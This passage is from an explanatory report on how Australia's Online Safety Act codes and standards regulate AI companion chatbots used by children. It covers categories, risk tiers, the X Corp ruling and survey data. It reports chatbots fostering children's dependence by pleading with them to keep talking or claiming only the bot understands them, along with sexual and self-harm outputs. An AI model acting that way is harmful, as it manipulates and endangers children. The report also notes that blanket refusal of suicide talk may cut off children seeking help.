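# How Australia's online safety laws regulate AI companions for children

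## AI companions and the Australian law that governs them

An AI companion is a chatbot that its maker designs or markets to act as a friend, partner or character in a continuing relationship with the user. Character.AI, Replika and Chai are among the best known. Australia has had enforceable rules on what such chatbots may generate for children since 9 March 2026, and in November 2026 its Parliament passed a further law that covers chatbots that foster a child's emotional dependence. Most of the rules now in force rest on the Online Safety Act 2021, a federal law that predates ChatGPT by more than a year. The regulator is the eSafety Commissioner, and both the Commissioner and the supporting office are called eSafety.

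### Companions and general-purpose chatbots

General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer questions and help with tasks. An AI companion can run on the same sort of language model, the system that generates the replies, but its maker adds features that give it a character and a memory. The user picks or writes a persona, with a name and a temperament, and the model generates every reply in that character. The app saves details from earlier conversations and supplies them to the model again, so the character appears to know the user. According to eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, companions "remember details, and can seem caring or intimate".

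Users usually role-play with a character, acting out a story such as an adventure or a romance. eSafety's *AI chatbots and companions*, an advisory for parents and teachers, lists "the naughty classmate" and "the stepmother" as examples of characters, and notes that some apps sell sexually explicit conversation through premium subscriptions. Many apps also generate messages that encourage the user to stay or come back, a kind of design that the advisory links to overuse and dependency. By early 2025, eSafety knew of more than 100 companions, many of them free.

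### How many Australian children use them

The best figures come from *Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026), a survey by eSafety's own researchers of 1,950 children aged 10 to 17, conducted between 2 February and 4 March 2026. Eight per cent had ever used an AI companion and 4 per cent had used one in the previous four weeks, compared with 78 and 65 per cent for AI assistants. Character.AI was the most common companion, used by 5 per cent of the children surveyed, followed by Anima AI and Chai at 2 per cent each. If the same share holds across the roughly 2.5 million Australians of that age, about 200,000 children have used an AI companion.

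Fieldwork ended five days before the new rules on chatbots took effect, so these numbers are a baseline and do not measure the rules' effect. The researchers recruited children through their parents from a commercial online panel, which is not a random sample. The children also reported their own use, and some may not have reported using a companion. Among parents whose child had used one, only 43 per cent knew, compared with 85 per cent for assistants. That gap may come from parents' unfamiliarity with the apps, but it is also consistent with some concealment, in which case the 8 per cent figure is too low.

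Ten per cent of teenagers had tried a companion, compared with 6 per cent of children aged 10 to 12. The rate was 17 per cent among children with a diagnosed mental health condition. Among teenagers who described themselves as gay, bisexual, queer or similar, or who were still working out their sexuality, it was 27 per cent, compared with 8 per cent among their straight peers. The 17 and 27 per cent figures are each based on about 25 companion users, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the pattern of higher use in these two groups.

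The survey also shows that a product's marketing is a poor guide to whether children use it for personal purposes. Herbert and colleagues sorted products by how they were marketed, which was the only practical way, and then asked children how they used them. Half of the children who had used an assistant had used it for something personal, such as getting health advice or chatting about their feelings, compared with 45 per cent of companion users. Companion users more often role-played, flirted or chatted about their interests (43 per cent against 28), while assistant users more often sought personal advice (46 per cent against 28). Assistants now offer memory and personalisation as well. A law that applied only to products sold as companions would therefore miss most of the children who confide in a chatbot. Australia's codes avoid this problem because a provider's duties depend on the legal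 category of its service and on what its chatbot can generate, not on how the product is marketed.

### The harms that prompted action

eSafety began to warn about companions a year before it had these figures. In February 2025 eSafety's *New safety advisory warns unrestricted chatbots threaten child development* announced flatly that children were using chatbots "for hours daily". The advisory that it publicised was more careful, and attributed the same point to "recent reports" about some children. It also cited the suicide of a 14-year-old boy in the United States, which it linked to heavy use of a service built without safety in mind. A link of that kind is an allegation about cause, and the advisory offered no study to support it.

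The stronger claims came in September 2025, when eSafety registered the codes that now cover chatbots. In eSafety's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide*, Commissioner Julie Inman Grant cited "anecdotal reports" of children as young as 10 spending up to five hours a day with companions, at times in sexual conversation. She also said chatbots had "allegedly" encouraged suicidal thoughts and self-harm. A month later, eSafety ordered four companion companies to explain their safeguards. It again attributed concerns that chatbots encourage suicide, self-harm and disordered eating to others, but stated as fact that they can have sexually explicit conversations with minors.

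In the 2026 survey, 20 per cent of children who had used any assistant or companion reported at least one potentially inappropriate or harmful interaction. Six per cent had received harmful advice, including 4 per cent who saw a reply suggesting it was fine to do something that might hurt them. Among teenage users, 7 per cent had received nude or sexual images or had chatted about kissing or sex with the tool. The most common complaint, reported by 13 per cent, was what the researchers call controlling behaviour: replies that tried to keep children talking when they wanted to stop (8 per cent), suggested only the chatbot understood them (5 per cent), or suggested they would not be okay without it (4 per cent).

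None of these percentages is specific to companions, because the survey covered companions and assistants together, and most respondents had used only assistants. Herbert and colleagues could not tell whether teenagers had requested the sexual material. The survey recorded how often children used the tools (20 per cent of users did so at least daily) but not for how long, so the five-hour figure remains an anecdote. The survey does establish that harmful outputs reached an appreciable minority of children, but it could not establish whether, or how often, those outputs caused lasting injury.

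### How eSafety makes a rule

Parliament left the detailed rules to others, with industry writing the first draft. The Act divides the online industry into eight sections (Federal Register of Legislation, 2021). They include social media, search engines, app stores and "designated internet services", a broad category for websites and apps that are neither social media nor messaging services. Most stand-alone chatbots are designated internet services.

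eSafety starts by sending a notice to an association that represents a section, asking for an industry code on named matters and allowing at least 120 days. The association must publish its draft, invite comments from the public and from companies for at least 30 days, and consult eSafety. The Commissioner then applies the central test: on matters of substantial relevance to the community, does the draft provide "appropriate community safeguards"? If she is satisfied that it does, she may register the code, which then binds every provider in that section. If she is not, she may write an industry standard herself, after a comment period of her own.

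The eSafety Commissioner has used both industry codes and standards. The first round dealt with the worst material, such as child sexual abuse and the promotion of terrorism, and produced the Unlawful Material Codes and Standards. According to the Australian Government's *eSafety Commissioner makes decision on industry codes*, five of the eight draft codes passed in 2023. A sixth, for search engines, followed later that year. According to a release carried by Medianet (2023), eSafety rejected the drafts for messaging and designated internet services because they lacked appropriate safeguards. It wrote standards for those two sections instead.

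The second round produced the nine Age-Restricted Material Codes, which cover material that is lawful for adults but unsuitable for children. This time the threat of a standard was enough. eSafety's *Overview of the Phase 2 Industry Codes* (2025) recounts that in April 2025 the Commissioner told the associations their drafts would probably fail the test, and the associations revised them. In June she registered three codes and asked for changes to the others. One of her main objections was that the measures on companion chatbots did not cover companion features inside messaging services and social media. The codes she registered in September 2025 do cover those features. eSafety describes the codes as drafted "by industry, for industry", but the regulator's power to refuse registration shaped the rules on companion chatbots.

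The choice between code and standard has consequences. Parliament can disallow a standard but has no such power over a code, as eSafety has pointed out. Penalties differ as well. Under the guidance in eSafety's *Online Safety Codes and Standards* (2025), eSafety can take a provider that breaches a standard straight to court for a civil penalty. For a breach of a code, it must first issue a direction to comply, and only disobedience to that direction exposes the provider to a penalty. The maximum for a company is 150,000 penalty units of A$330 each, or A$49.5 million. (The 2021 Act set the basic figure at 500 units; it is now 30,000, with five times as much for a corporation.)

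Once a code has been registered for 180 days, eSafety can find it deficient, ask the association to fix it and, if the fix is inadequate, replace the code with a standard. The codes that cover chatbots reached 180 days in March 2026, just as they took effect.

eSafety also has a tool for getting information. The Basic Online Safety Expectations are a ministerial statement of what services should do to keep Australians safe. A provider that falls short of them breaks no enforceable rule, but eSafety can issue a transparency notice, a legal demand that the provider report how it meets them. The orders to the four companion companies in October 2025 were notices of this type.

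### Film ratings applied to conversation

For the boundary between harmful and acceptable material, Parliament turned to an older system. The National Classification Scheme is a joint arrangement of the federal, state and territory governments, which Classification Board's *Classification annual report 2021* traces to an agreement and a federal Act of 1995. Under it the Classification Board rates films, computer games and certain publications. Three of its ratings matter for online safety:

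- **RC (Refused Classification)** covers the worst material, including child sexual exploitation and the advocacy of terrorism, and also depictions of certain sexual fetishes.
- **X18+** covers films that show actual sex between consenting adults.
- **R18+** covers high-impact material for adults: realistically simulated sex, and strong nudity, violence, drug use, language or themes. Suicide is one such theme.

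Under the Online Safety Act, RC material is "class 1", while X18+ and R18+ material is "class 2". The Age-Restricted Material Codes cover class 2 material and the fetish pornography that falls under RC. The associations aimed the codes' strictest measures at pornography, high-impact violence and material that encourages self-harm, suicide or disordered eating.

The Act applies a hypothetical test to chats, which are not films and will never go before the Board. Material that is not a film, game or publication counts as class 2 if the Board would be likely to rate it R18+ or X18+ when classifying it in a way corresponding to a film. eSafety's *Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code (Class 1C and Class 2 Material)* (2025) uses the same kind of test in one of its definitions, which includes unclassified films that would probably receive the rating.

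Using film classification standards gives the regulator terms that have been in use for three decades, and Parliament does not have to define pornography again. But the standards are hard to apply to a companion, because the Board classifies a finished work once, as a whole, while a companion generates new text in reply to each message from the child. Its provider must predict how the Board would have rated a conversation that has not happened yet. eSafety's guidance offers some help by noting that impact may be higher where content is detailed, prolonged, realistic or "encourages interactivity". Companion chat is inherently interactive, which suggests that a scene could be rated more severely there than in print.

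The larger difficulty is that the ratings don't cover some harmful messages. Telling a lonely child that only the chatbot understands them would be unlikely to earn a film an R18+ rating, but messages like this belong to the most common group of complaints in eSafety's survey. Parliament responded to this gap with the 2026 Act, which lists simulated intimacy that fosters a child's dependence as a harm.

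### Timeline

- **23 July 2021:** The Online Safety Act receives Royal Assent, as HSF Kramer's *Key online safety measures and status* (2025) records.
- **2022:** The Act comes into force, and the government registers the Basic Online Safety Expectations.
- **11 April 2022:** eSafety asks industry for the first codes, a date listed with those of the other first-round instruments in eSafety's *Register of industry codes and industry standards for online safety*.
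- **16 June 2023:** eSafety registers five Unlawful Material Codes, which take effect on 16 December.
- **12 September 2023:** eSafety registers a sixth, for search engines, which takes effect on 12 March 2024.
- **May 2024:** The government amends the Basic Online Safety Expectations to address generative AI.
- **21 June 2024:** eSafety registers the two Unlawful Material Standards, which take effect on 22 December.
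- **1 July 2024:** eSafety asks industry for the Age-Restricted Material Codes.
- **10 December 2024:** The social media minimum age becomes law.
- **18 February 2025:** eSafety issues its advisory on AI companions, dated by Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner issued online safety advisory on risks of AI chatbots*.
- **27 June 2025:** eSafety registers the first three Age-Restricted Material Codes.
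- **9 September 2025:** eSafety registers the other six, including those that cover chatbots.
- **16 October 2025:** eSafety sends transparency notices to the companies behind Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi.
- **10 December 2025:** The social media minimum age takes effect.
- **27 December 2025:** The first three Age-Restricted Material Codes take effect.
- **9 March 2026:** The remaining six take effect.
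- **March 2026:** eSafety publishes the four companies' answers, as Biometric Update's *Companion chatbots not doing enough to protect kids* reported.
- **27 June 2026:** Age checks for logged-in users of search engines fall due.
- **August 2026:** eSafety publishes its survey of children's chatbot use.
- **9 September 2026:** Age checks for 18+ apps in app stores fall due.
- **28 October 2026:** The House of Representatives passes the duty of care bill with an amendment on chatbots, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026).
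- **25 November 2026:** Parliament passes the bill, a date given in Children of the Digital Age's *Australia Makes Technology Companies Responsible for Preventing Online Harm* (2026).
- **December 2026:** The new duty is law but not yet in operation.

### The instruments

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it demands | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful Material Codes | Social media, search engines, app stores, hosting, internet providers, equipment makers | Action against child sexual exploitation, pro-terror and extreme violent material | In force |
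| Unlawful Material Standards | Messaging services and designated internet services, including most stand-alone chatbots | The same, under rules that eSafety wrote | In force |
| Age-Restricted Material Codes | All eight sections of the industry | Protection of under-18s from pornography, self-harm and high-impact violent material | In force |
| Social media minimum age | Age-restricted social media platforms | Reasonable steps to stop under-16s having accounts | In force |
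| Basic Online Safety Expectations | Social media, messaging and designated internet services | Reasonable steps to keep users safe; reports when eSafety requires them | In force; only the reporting is enforceable |
| Digital duty of care | Online services, including social media, games and apps | A safe online environment, with chatbot-fostered dependence in children among the listed harms | Passed, not yet in operation |

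## How a companion service is sorted into a legal category

Each provider initially decides which legal category its service falls into. Four of the Act's eight categories matter most for chatbots. A social media service has the sole or primary purpose of social interaction between two or more users, and lets them link to each other and post material. A relevant electronic service lets users communicate with other users by email, text message, instant message or chat, or play online games with them. An app distribution service, such as an app store, lets people download apps. Almost anything else that gives people access to material over the internet is a designated internet service.

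These definitions depend on contact between people. The eSafety Commissioner's *Consolidated Industry Codes of Practice for the Online Industry* (2025), whose common terms open every Age-Restricted Material Code, defines an end-user as a natural person. A child who chats with a character is therefore not communicating with another end-user, so a stand-alone chatbot is not legally a chat service, even if it looks like one. eSafety's December 2025 guidance accordingly lists services that let users generate material with machine learning as designated internet services.

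Each service follows one set of rules on unlawful material and one on age-restricted material. If a service could fit two codes, the code closest to its predominant purpose generally applies. A company with several services must classify each one. To tell the services apart, eSafety looks at whether each has its own sign-up and terms, how users reach it, and how closely its functions are integrated with the others.

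### The X Corp ruling

eSafety made an exception for services that carry messages. Its standard on unlawful material for relevant electronic services took effect on 22 December 2024 and applied "to the exclusion of any industry code". On eSafety's reading, a social network with direct messages was also a relevant electronic service, so it had to follow this standard instead of the social media code. X Corp, which runs the social network X, sued in May 2025, according to Information Age's *X wins lawsuit against Australia's eSafety Commissioner*.

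The Federal Court ruled for X Corp in *X Corp v eSafety Commissioner* on 12 August 2026. Justice Raper (2026) traced the disputed clause to a late change. eSafety's 2023 draft would have applied whichever instrument better matched a service's predominant functionality. DIGI, an industry association to which X Corp belongs, asked for a test of predominant purpose instead. eSafety adopted that test for designated internet services but dropped any such test for relevant electronic services. According to an internal email of May 2024, it did so to stop "forum shopping" between the standard and the social media code.

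Both sides agreed that X is a social media service, but they disagreed about whether it could also be a relevant electronic service. Raper held that it could not, mainly because of the "sole or primary purpose" test in the definition of social media. She reasoned that Parliament knew people on social networks message each other. If messaging alone put a network in a second category, the two categories would overlap so heavily that the test would have almost no effect.

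She found support in the rest of the Act. It has a rule for conflicts between a code and a standard, but none for conflicts between two codes or two standards. It also provides for separate Basic Online Safety Expectations for each type of service, and the Commissioner conceded that these could in theory contradict each other. Finally, eSafety's reading would have let it impose a standard on companies that already had a registered code, even though standards are a fallback under the Act.

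The Commissioner replied, reasonably, that Parliament expressly ruled out overlap for designated internet services but not for the other two categories. Raper answered that the primary-purpose test also rules out overlap. That is persuasive for a network like X, but it is an inference from the structure of the Act, and an appeal court could weigh it differently. Coverage on 12 and 13 August, including Australasian Lawyer's *Federal Court frees X Corp from second online safety standard* (2026), mentioned no appeal, and it is unclear whether the Commissioner has lodged one since.

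The standard still stands. MLex's *X wins challenge to Australian online-safety standard* (2026) pointed out that X Corp won on the threshold question of whether the standard applied to it, so the court did not consider whether the standard was valid. Raper added that eSafety could still write a standard for social media if it found the existing code deficient.

### How the rules divide up AI services

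Designated internet services are so varied that both sets of rules divide them further. Both use the label "high impact generative AI DIS" (DIS is short for designated internet service) for a service that lets users produce material with machine learning and is capable of generating certain restricted kinds. The restricted kinds differ. In the eSafety Commissioner's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024), one of the two Unlawful Material Standards, the threshold is roughly material that would be rated X18+ or refused classification. In the eSafety Commissioner's *Schedule 6* (2025), the Age-Restricted Material Code for the same services, the threshold is lower and there are five kinds:

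- online pornography
- high-impact sexually explicit material
- material that encourages or instructs in suicide, self-injury or disordered eating
- high-impact violence
- encouragement of, or instruction in, serious violence against a person

A note in the code confirms that the category includes AI companion chatbots that meet the definition.

The difference matters for companions that produce only text. Under the code, sexually explicit material includes descriptions of sexual activity, so written role-play can count. High-impact violence is limited to images, so a gory story in prose does not count, although written encouragement to kill someone does. The standard fits text less well because it refers to films, computer games and publications, and the codes' common terms limit "publication" to things like books and magazines. eSafety avoids this problem in its guidance by treating the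 threshold as covering any material that would be rated X18+ or refused classification. On that reading, a chatbot that could write child sexual abuse material would be in the high impact category under both instruments, but one that could write only explicit scenes between adults might be in it under the code alone.

A service stays out of the category if its controls make the risk of generating restricted material "immaterial". According to eSafety, a risk is immaterial if its consequences are likely to be insignificant or its likelihood is very low. eSafety considers the consequences of generating restricted material almost always significant, so the likelihood must be very low. Its guidance gives no figure for "very low". eSafety considers virtual girlfriend apps more likely to be high-risk because they are interactive, and warns that even general-purpose services that ban restricted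 material usually carry some risk that users will bypass the safeguards.

A provider can therefore take its service out of the category by improving its filters, and a model update that weakens those filters can put the service back in. The provider also has to know how its chatbot behaves before it can tell which rules apply.

If a service is in the high impact category, the Age-Restricted Material Code then requires its provider to rate the risk that Australian children will use it to generate each of the five kinds of material as high (Tier 1), moderate (Tier 2) or low (Tier 3). The provider must consider the ages of its users, how many children hold accounts and what controls it has. A service whose main purpose is to generate one of the five kinds, such as an app built for erotic role-play, is automatically Tier 1 for that kind. The first assessments were due by 9 September 2026, six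 months after the code took effect. Most providers have to send eSafety the result only if it asks.

The company that offers the finished chatbot is responsible for it, even if it runs on a model that another company trained and supplies to businesses. eSafety's guidance classifies the supplier's service as an enterprise service, which both instruments treat as low risk. The companion's provider must work out what its product can generate with the characters, instructions and filters it has added.

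### What counts as a companion inside a larger service

Chatbots built into social networks and messaging services have a separate definition. Under the common terms registered by the eSafety Commissioner, a feature is an "AI companion chatbot feature" if it uses machine learning to let a user produce material, can generate at least one of the five restricted kinds of material and lacks controls that make the risk of doing so immaterial, and is "designed to simulate personal relationships through human-like conversations". A note distinguishes these features from productivity assistants and describes a personal relationship as "a friendship or intimate-partner relationship".

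This definition is much narrower than the ordinary meaning of "companion". A social network might design a character as a child's best friend, and the character might urge the child to keep talking late into the night, but it is not a companion chatbot feature if it reliably refuses to produce the five kinds of material. Parliament dealt with emotional dependence separately, in the 2026 Act.

On a literal reading of the note, the relationship condition excludes a chatbot designed as a tutor, a therapist or a simulation of a dead grandparent, because none of these is a friend or partner. A child's attachment to the chatbot does not change this, because the test concerns how it was designed. The narrator of an adventure story is probably excluded too, although a love interest within the story might not be. The definition does not specify how to prove design, but the obvious evidence would be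 the feature's marketing, its default characters and the instructions its provider gives the model.

A stand-alone chatbot website or app that can generate restricted material may be in the high impact category whether or not it simulates a relationship.

### Four cases

| Case | Category under the Act | Rules on unlawful material | Rules on age-restricted material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone companion app | Designated internet service | Standard for designated internet services | Code for designated internet services; high impact category unless controls make the risk immaterial |
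| General-purpose assistant used as a friend | Usually a designated internet service | Same standard | Same code and same test |
| Character bot inside a social network | Part of a social media service | Social media code of 2023 | Social media code; extra rules if the bot meets the companion definition |
| Open-weight model on the user's own computer | The download site is a designated internet service; the chat has no category | Standard covers the download site only | Code covers the download site only |

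**A stand-alone companion app** is easiest to classify when users talk only to characters. If users can also chat with each other, the category is less clear. The definition of a relevant electronic service has no primary-purpose test, and a service that meets it cannot be a designated internet service under the Act. On a literal reading, a small chat room for users could make the whole app a relevant electronic service, and the narrower companion definition would then apply. Raper's reasoning suggests that a court would resist letting a minor feature decide the category, but her ruling concerned social media and did not settle this. The app store that carries the companion is a separate provider with its own duties.

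A general-purpose assistant is categorised by what it can generate, so its category does not change when a lonely teenager treats it as a friend. If its controls leave only a very low likelihood that it will generate restricted material, it is outside the high impact category, though its provider must still assess the risk that children will encounter pornography or self-harm material. If the controls fall short, the assistant belongs in the same category as a companion app. An assistant that offered erotica to adults would also be in that category, even with an age check, because the definition covers what any user can generate. The provider would consider the age check later, when rating the risk to children.

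The code automatically treats a "general purpose DIS" as low risk. The term covers web browsers and websites that mainly provide information for purposes such as business, health, news or education, not general-purpose chatbots. Any chat function may be used only for business, informational or government service or support purposes, so an assistant that also writes stories and discusses a user's break-up is unlikely to qualify. For a chatbot built into a search engine, eSafety applies the search engine codes.

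**A character bot inside a social network** falls under the eSafety Commissioner's *Schedule 4* (2025), the Age-Restricted Material Code for the core features of social media. Messaging is covered by a separate code, but *Schedule 4* defines messaging as private communication between two or more end-users. A one-to-one chat with a bot does not meet that definition, so it stays under the core code. A bot that joins a group chat among children is harder to classify, because the group chat also carries messages between people.

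A social network assesses a companion feature separately, for all five kinds of restricted material. It assesses an assistant that is not designed to simulate a relationship only as part of its general risk assessment, which covers pornography, self-harm material and high-impact violence. If the company offered the same assistant through its own app, with weak controls, it would have to assess the assistant for all five kinds. The codes mostly avoid relying on how a company presents a stand-alone chatbot, but inside a social network the distinction between companion and assistant matters.

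The X Corp ruling changes which rules on unlawful material apply to such a bot. Despite eSafety's December 2025 guidance, a network whose primary purpose is social interaction now follows the industry's 2023 code, under which penalties take longer to impose. The rules on age-restricted material hardly change, because the codes that contain them already classified each service by its predominant purpose and included a second social media code for messaging features.

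The ruling also makes it hard to treat a chatbot that is integral to a social network as a separate designated internet service. A company that offers the same chatbot both inside its network and through a separate app with its own sign-up probably runs two services in two categories. Grok, a chatbot available on X and in its own app, is a likely example, although the case did not concern it. The eSafety Commissioner's *Schedule 5 Relevant Electronic Services Online Safety Code* (2025), a parallel code, covers bots inside messaging apps and multiplayer games and uses the same definition of a companion feature.

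**An open-weight model** is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Both the standard and the code use the term "model distribution platform" for a site, such as Hugging Face, that offers models and lets users upload more. The code doesn't require such a platform to do a risk assessment, and the platform's duties under the code mostly concern terms of use, enforcement and complaints. A developer that posts only its own models is not a model distribution platform, because outsiders cannot upload anything. It would be an enterprise service or some other designated internet service, depending on who its customers are.

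Both instruments treat material that a user generates with a downloaded model as outside the site's service, unless the material is stored on the site or accessible through it. The standard makes a limited exception in its rules on reports and complaints. When the model runs on a child's own computer, no one delivers its replies over the internet, so there is no designated internet service and no provider is responsible under these rules for what the model generates.

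A similar gap affects some chatbots that do run online. Notes in the eSafety Commissioner's standard and in the code keep a model distribution platform out of the high impact category even if visitors can use its hosted models to generate restricted material on the site. A child could have much the same conversation there as on a companion app, but the platform's provider would have lighter duties. eSafety could argue that a site built mainly for companion chat has a different predominant purpose, but the notes make no exception for such a site.

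For a model on a home computer, the remaining safeguards depend on how the child obtained it. An app store that distributes a program for chatting with local models has duties under the codes for app stores. Those codes do not apply if the child downloads the program directly from its maker's website, because eSafety's guidance does not count downloads from third-party websites as app distribution.

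## What the codes require of a companion's outputs

A provider whose companion app is in the high impact category must work out which of five kinds of restricted material children are likely to generate with it. The provider's duties depend on the risk for each kind, so an app can be subject to strict rules on sexual role-play and almost none on violence.

### The five kinds of material

The Online Safety Act defines "material" broadly enough to include text, speech, music and images, so, as eSafety points out, the codes apply to text-based companions. Under the same definition, they also apply to voice chats. But the common terms eSafety registered for the codes define some kinds of restricted material more narrowly.

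| Kind | What it covers | Generated text or speech | Generated images and video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online pornography | Actual or realistically simulated sex, high-impact nudity, certain fetishes | Fetish material only | Yes, including deepfakes |
| High-impact sexually explicit material | Descriptions of sexual activity "in a high impact manner" | Yes | Mostly covered as online pornography |
| Self-harm material | Encouragement or promotion of, or instruction in, suicide, deliberate self-injury, or an eating disorder and associated behaviour | Yes | Yes |
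| High-impact violence material | Shocking, gratuitous or exploitative images of violence or gore | No | Yes, if real or "presented as if they are real" |
| Violence instruction material | Encouragement or promotion of, or instruction in, violence intended to kill or cause grievous bodily harm | Yes | Yes |

Apart from the fetish material, all of this must also be class 2, the equivalent of an R18+ or X18+ film. A kiss in a romance would fall well below that threshold. Telling a teenager it is fine to skip lunch might also fall below it, but a detailed plan for fasting and hiding it from parents would probably meet it. The codes give no examples of either.

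The self-harm definition does not cover discussion of self-harm, so a companion may let a teenager talk about wanting to die and may reply with sympathy and a helpline number. A provider that blocks every mention of suicide goes further than the codes require, and may cut off a child who was asking for help.

Providers must develop their own way of categorising material, "informed by" the Board's process, but they do not have to send any chats to the Board. They may use flags or triggers for large volumes of material. For a chatbot this would normally mean a classifier, a second model that labels messages as sexual, violent and so on. Two providers, or a provider and eSafety, may categorise the same item differently, and under the common terms this does not by itself indicate a breach.

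### From risk assessment to tier

The eSafety Commissioner's code for designated internet services, which covers stand-alone companion apps, sets out how a provider must assess its app's risk. The provider must write a plan and a method in advance, assign the assessment to people with relevant skills, and record the result with reasons. It must consider whether the app allows each kind of material and how much of the app's content that material is likely to be. It must also consider the app's purpose, its terms of use and how the service is likely to change. If the result falls between two risk tiers, eSafety expects the provider to choose the higher one.

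The test for each kind of material is how likely Australian children are to generate it on the service. The code makes no exception for a child who works hard to get around a filter, or for a chatbot that turns a conversation sexual unprompted. It also treats everyone under 18 alike.

The provider must take its existing controls into account when it assesses risk, which makes the assessment slightly circular. An effective age check lowers the risk to children, perhaps as far as Tier 3, where the code no longer requires an age check. The provider could not then safely drop the check, because the risk would rise again. The common terms base the tier on objective criteria, so eSafety can dispute a provider's rating if it considers it too low.

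These are the main duties for a stand-alone companion in the high impact category:

| Duty | Tier 1 (high) | Tier 2 (moderate) | Tier 3 (low) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check age and keep children out | Yes | Either this or prevention | No |
| Prevent the output, test the model and fix faults | No separate duty | Either this or an age check | No |
| Set and enforce terms on restricted material | Yes | Yes | No |
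| Provide a tool for reporting outputs | Yes, on the app's interface | Yes | No |
| Provide information on counselling services | Yes | No | No |
| Assess safeguards before a risky change | Yes | No | No |
| Notify eSafety of significant changes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Report on compliance when eSafety asks | Yes | Yes | No |

### Preventing the output or checking age

A Tier 1 provider must check users' ages "where technically feasible and reasonably practicable", and must stop those it identifies as children from going past the check. Asking users to tick a box declaring that they are over 18 is not enough. The provider can place the check at the entrance to the service or at the point where a user could start generating the restricted material. It must also test and monitor how well the check works.

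A Tier 2 provider can check ages in the same way. If it doesn't, it must run systems that prevent the chatbot from generating the material, regularly review and test its models, and promptly fix any problems the tests reveal. Guidance in the code allows for providers that don't control their model. A small company that rents a model from a large one cannot retrain it, but it can still filter messages or change the instructions behind a character.

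In March 2026 eSafety quoted Commissioner Julie Inman Grant as saying that companions in general could either prevent the content or check users' ages. The code offers this choice only at Tier 2, but the effect is similar at Tier 1, because a provider that builds good enough filters can reassess its app and move it to a lower tier or out of the high impact category. However, an app whose main purpose is to generate one of the five kinds of material stays in Tier 1 for that kind unless its provider changes the product itself.

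The choice also affects adults, because a provider that relies on prevention doesn't know who is a child and so has to apply its filters to every user. If the provider has an effective age check, the code doesn't restrict what adults generate.

### Crisis information, reports and changes

The registered code for stand-alone apps requires a provider with a Tier 1 rating for any kind of material to set up a place, on or reachable through its service, with online safety information that includes how to contact outside counselling and support. This is less than Inman Grant described when she said that the codes require companions to provide "appropriate crisis and mental health information and services". The code does not require the chatbot to give a helpline number to a child who mentions suicide, or the provider to offer counselling or support itself. Notifications and pop-ups are mentioned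 only in non-binding guidance.

The trigger for the duty to provide counselling information is also odd. The duty applies to an app that is Tier 1 for sexual text, even if its self-harm risk is low, but not to an app that is Tier 2 for self-harm material and everything else.

Reporting tools must be easy to find and use, and the provider must evaluate reports and act on them where appropriate. At Tier 1, the tools must be on the app's interface, and guidance recommends placing them where the user sees the material. But the duty covers only restricted material that the user thinks may break the service's terms, so the code does not require a tool for a child to report a character that pleads with them not to log off. Tier 1 providers must also accept complaints about their own compliance and refer to eSafety any serious ones they cannot resolve.

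A provider must repeat its risk assessment if it makes a change that would put the service in a higher tier. The code for stand-alone apps sets no deadline for this, but the eSafety Commissioner's code for the core features of social media allows up to six months after the change takes effect. A company can quickly replace the model behind a character, so a social network could replace the model several times before it had to reassess the risk.

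Before a Tier 1 provider makes a material change that is likely to significantly increase the risk of children generating restricted material, it must assess which features and settings could reduce that risk, and apply them where appropriate. Both Tier 1 and Tier 2 providers must notify eSafety of significant changes in functionality that affect the risk. Ideally they do so before announcing a change that increases it, but notifying eSafety in an annual report is enough.

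The same core duties apply to companion features inside larger services. eSafety's *Schedule 5* (2025), the code for messaging, dating and gaming services, contains the same rule for Tier 1 and the same choice for Tier 2. Providers of dating apps and most messaging apps are exempt from a general risk assessment, but they must still assess a companion feature. The listed duties for these features cover reporting tools, complaints and an assessment before risky changes, but do not separately require providers to give counselling information.

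### What general-purpose chatbots must do instead

A general-purpose chatbot has lighter duties if its controls are strong enough to keep it out of the high impact category. In its guidance, eSafety describes strong controls for a general-purpose model as classifiers and tools that match known material, applied to the training data, users' prompts and the model's outputs. It considers systems that intervene at all three stages the most effective.

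The provider of such an assistant assesses how likely children are to access or be exposed to two kinds of material on the service, online pornography and self-harm material, instead of five. If the assistant searches the web, this could include pages and images that it retrieves. If the risk is high, the provider must check ages. If the risk is high or moderate and the service bans the material, the provider must keep improving systems that detect the material and act on it before users encounter it.

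If the risk is low, the provider's only remaining duty is to notify eSafety of significant changes that are likely to raise or lower the risk of children generating pornography or self-harm material with AI. This duty does not apply to the provider of a companion in the high impact category that is Tier 3 for all five kinds, because the equivalent rule for that category stops at Tier 2. The provider of a well-controlled assistant may therefore have to notify eSafety of changes that the provider of a companion with weaker controls does not have to report.

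### Unlawful material, for users of every age

The Unlawful Material Standard for designated internet services protects adults as well as children, so a provider cannot satisfy it with an age check. The eSafety Commissioner has not replaced the version of June 2024, which is still in force. According to eSafety's guidance, unlawful material includes:

- child sexual exploitation material, including exploitative descriptions of a child
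- material that advocates terrorist acts
- depictions or descriptions of extreme crime, cruelty or violence without justification, and material that promotes or instructs in such acts
- less extreme crime and violence, and detailed instruction in or promotion of drug misuse, again without justification

The reference to descriptions of a child is the most important of these for a companion. On eSafety's reading, sexual role-play with a character written as a 14-year-old is unlawful material even if the user is 40 and no image exists. The words "without justification" mean that stories about crime and drugs may be allowed if they have literary, educational or medical merit.

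When the Commissioner registered the standard, eSafety's *Industry standards to tackle worst-of-the-worst online content a key step closer* (2024) singled out generative AI services that lack controls against high impact material. The standard's separate provisions on generative AI require providers to notify eSafety of changes that affect the generation of high impact material, and allow the Commissioner to demand their risk assessment documents. Every high impact generative AI service must also assess possible safeguards before a material change, whereas the age-restricted code requires this only of Tier 1 services.

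A companion's reply that encourages a teenager to stab a classmate could be violence instruction material under the code. If the reply is severe enough for the Board to refuse it classification, the standard applies instead, and the provider's duty no longer depends on the user's age.

### An example: a romance role-play app

Suppose a company runs Rosewood, an invented romance app. Users chat by text with characters that remember them, and they can ask a character for a picture. The app's minimum age is 13, and about 10,000 of its 60,000 Australian users are under 18. Users cannot contact each other, so the app is a designated internet service. It is in the high impact category because it readily writes explicit scenes.

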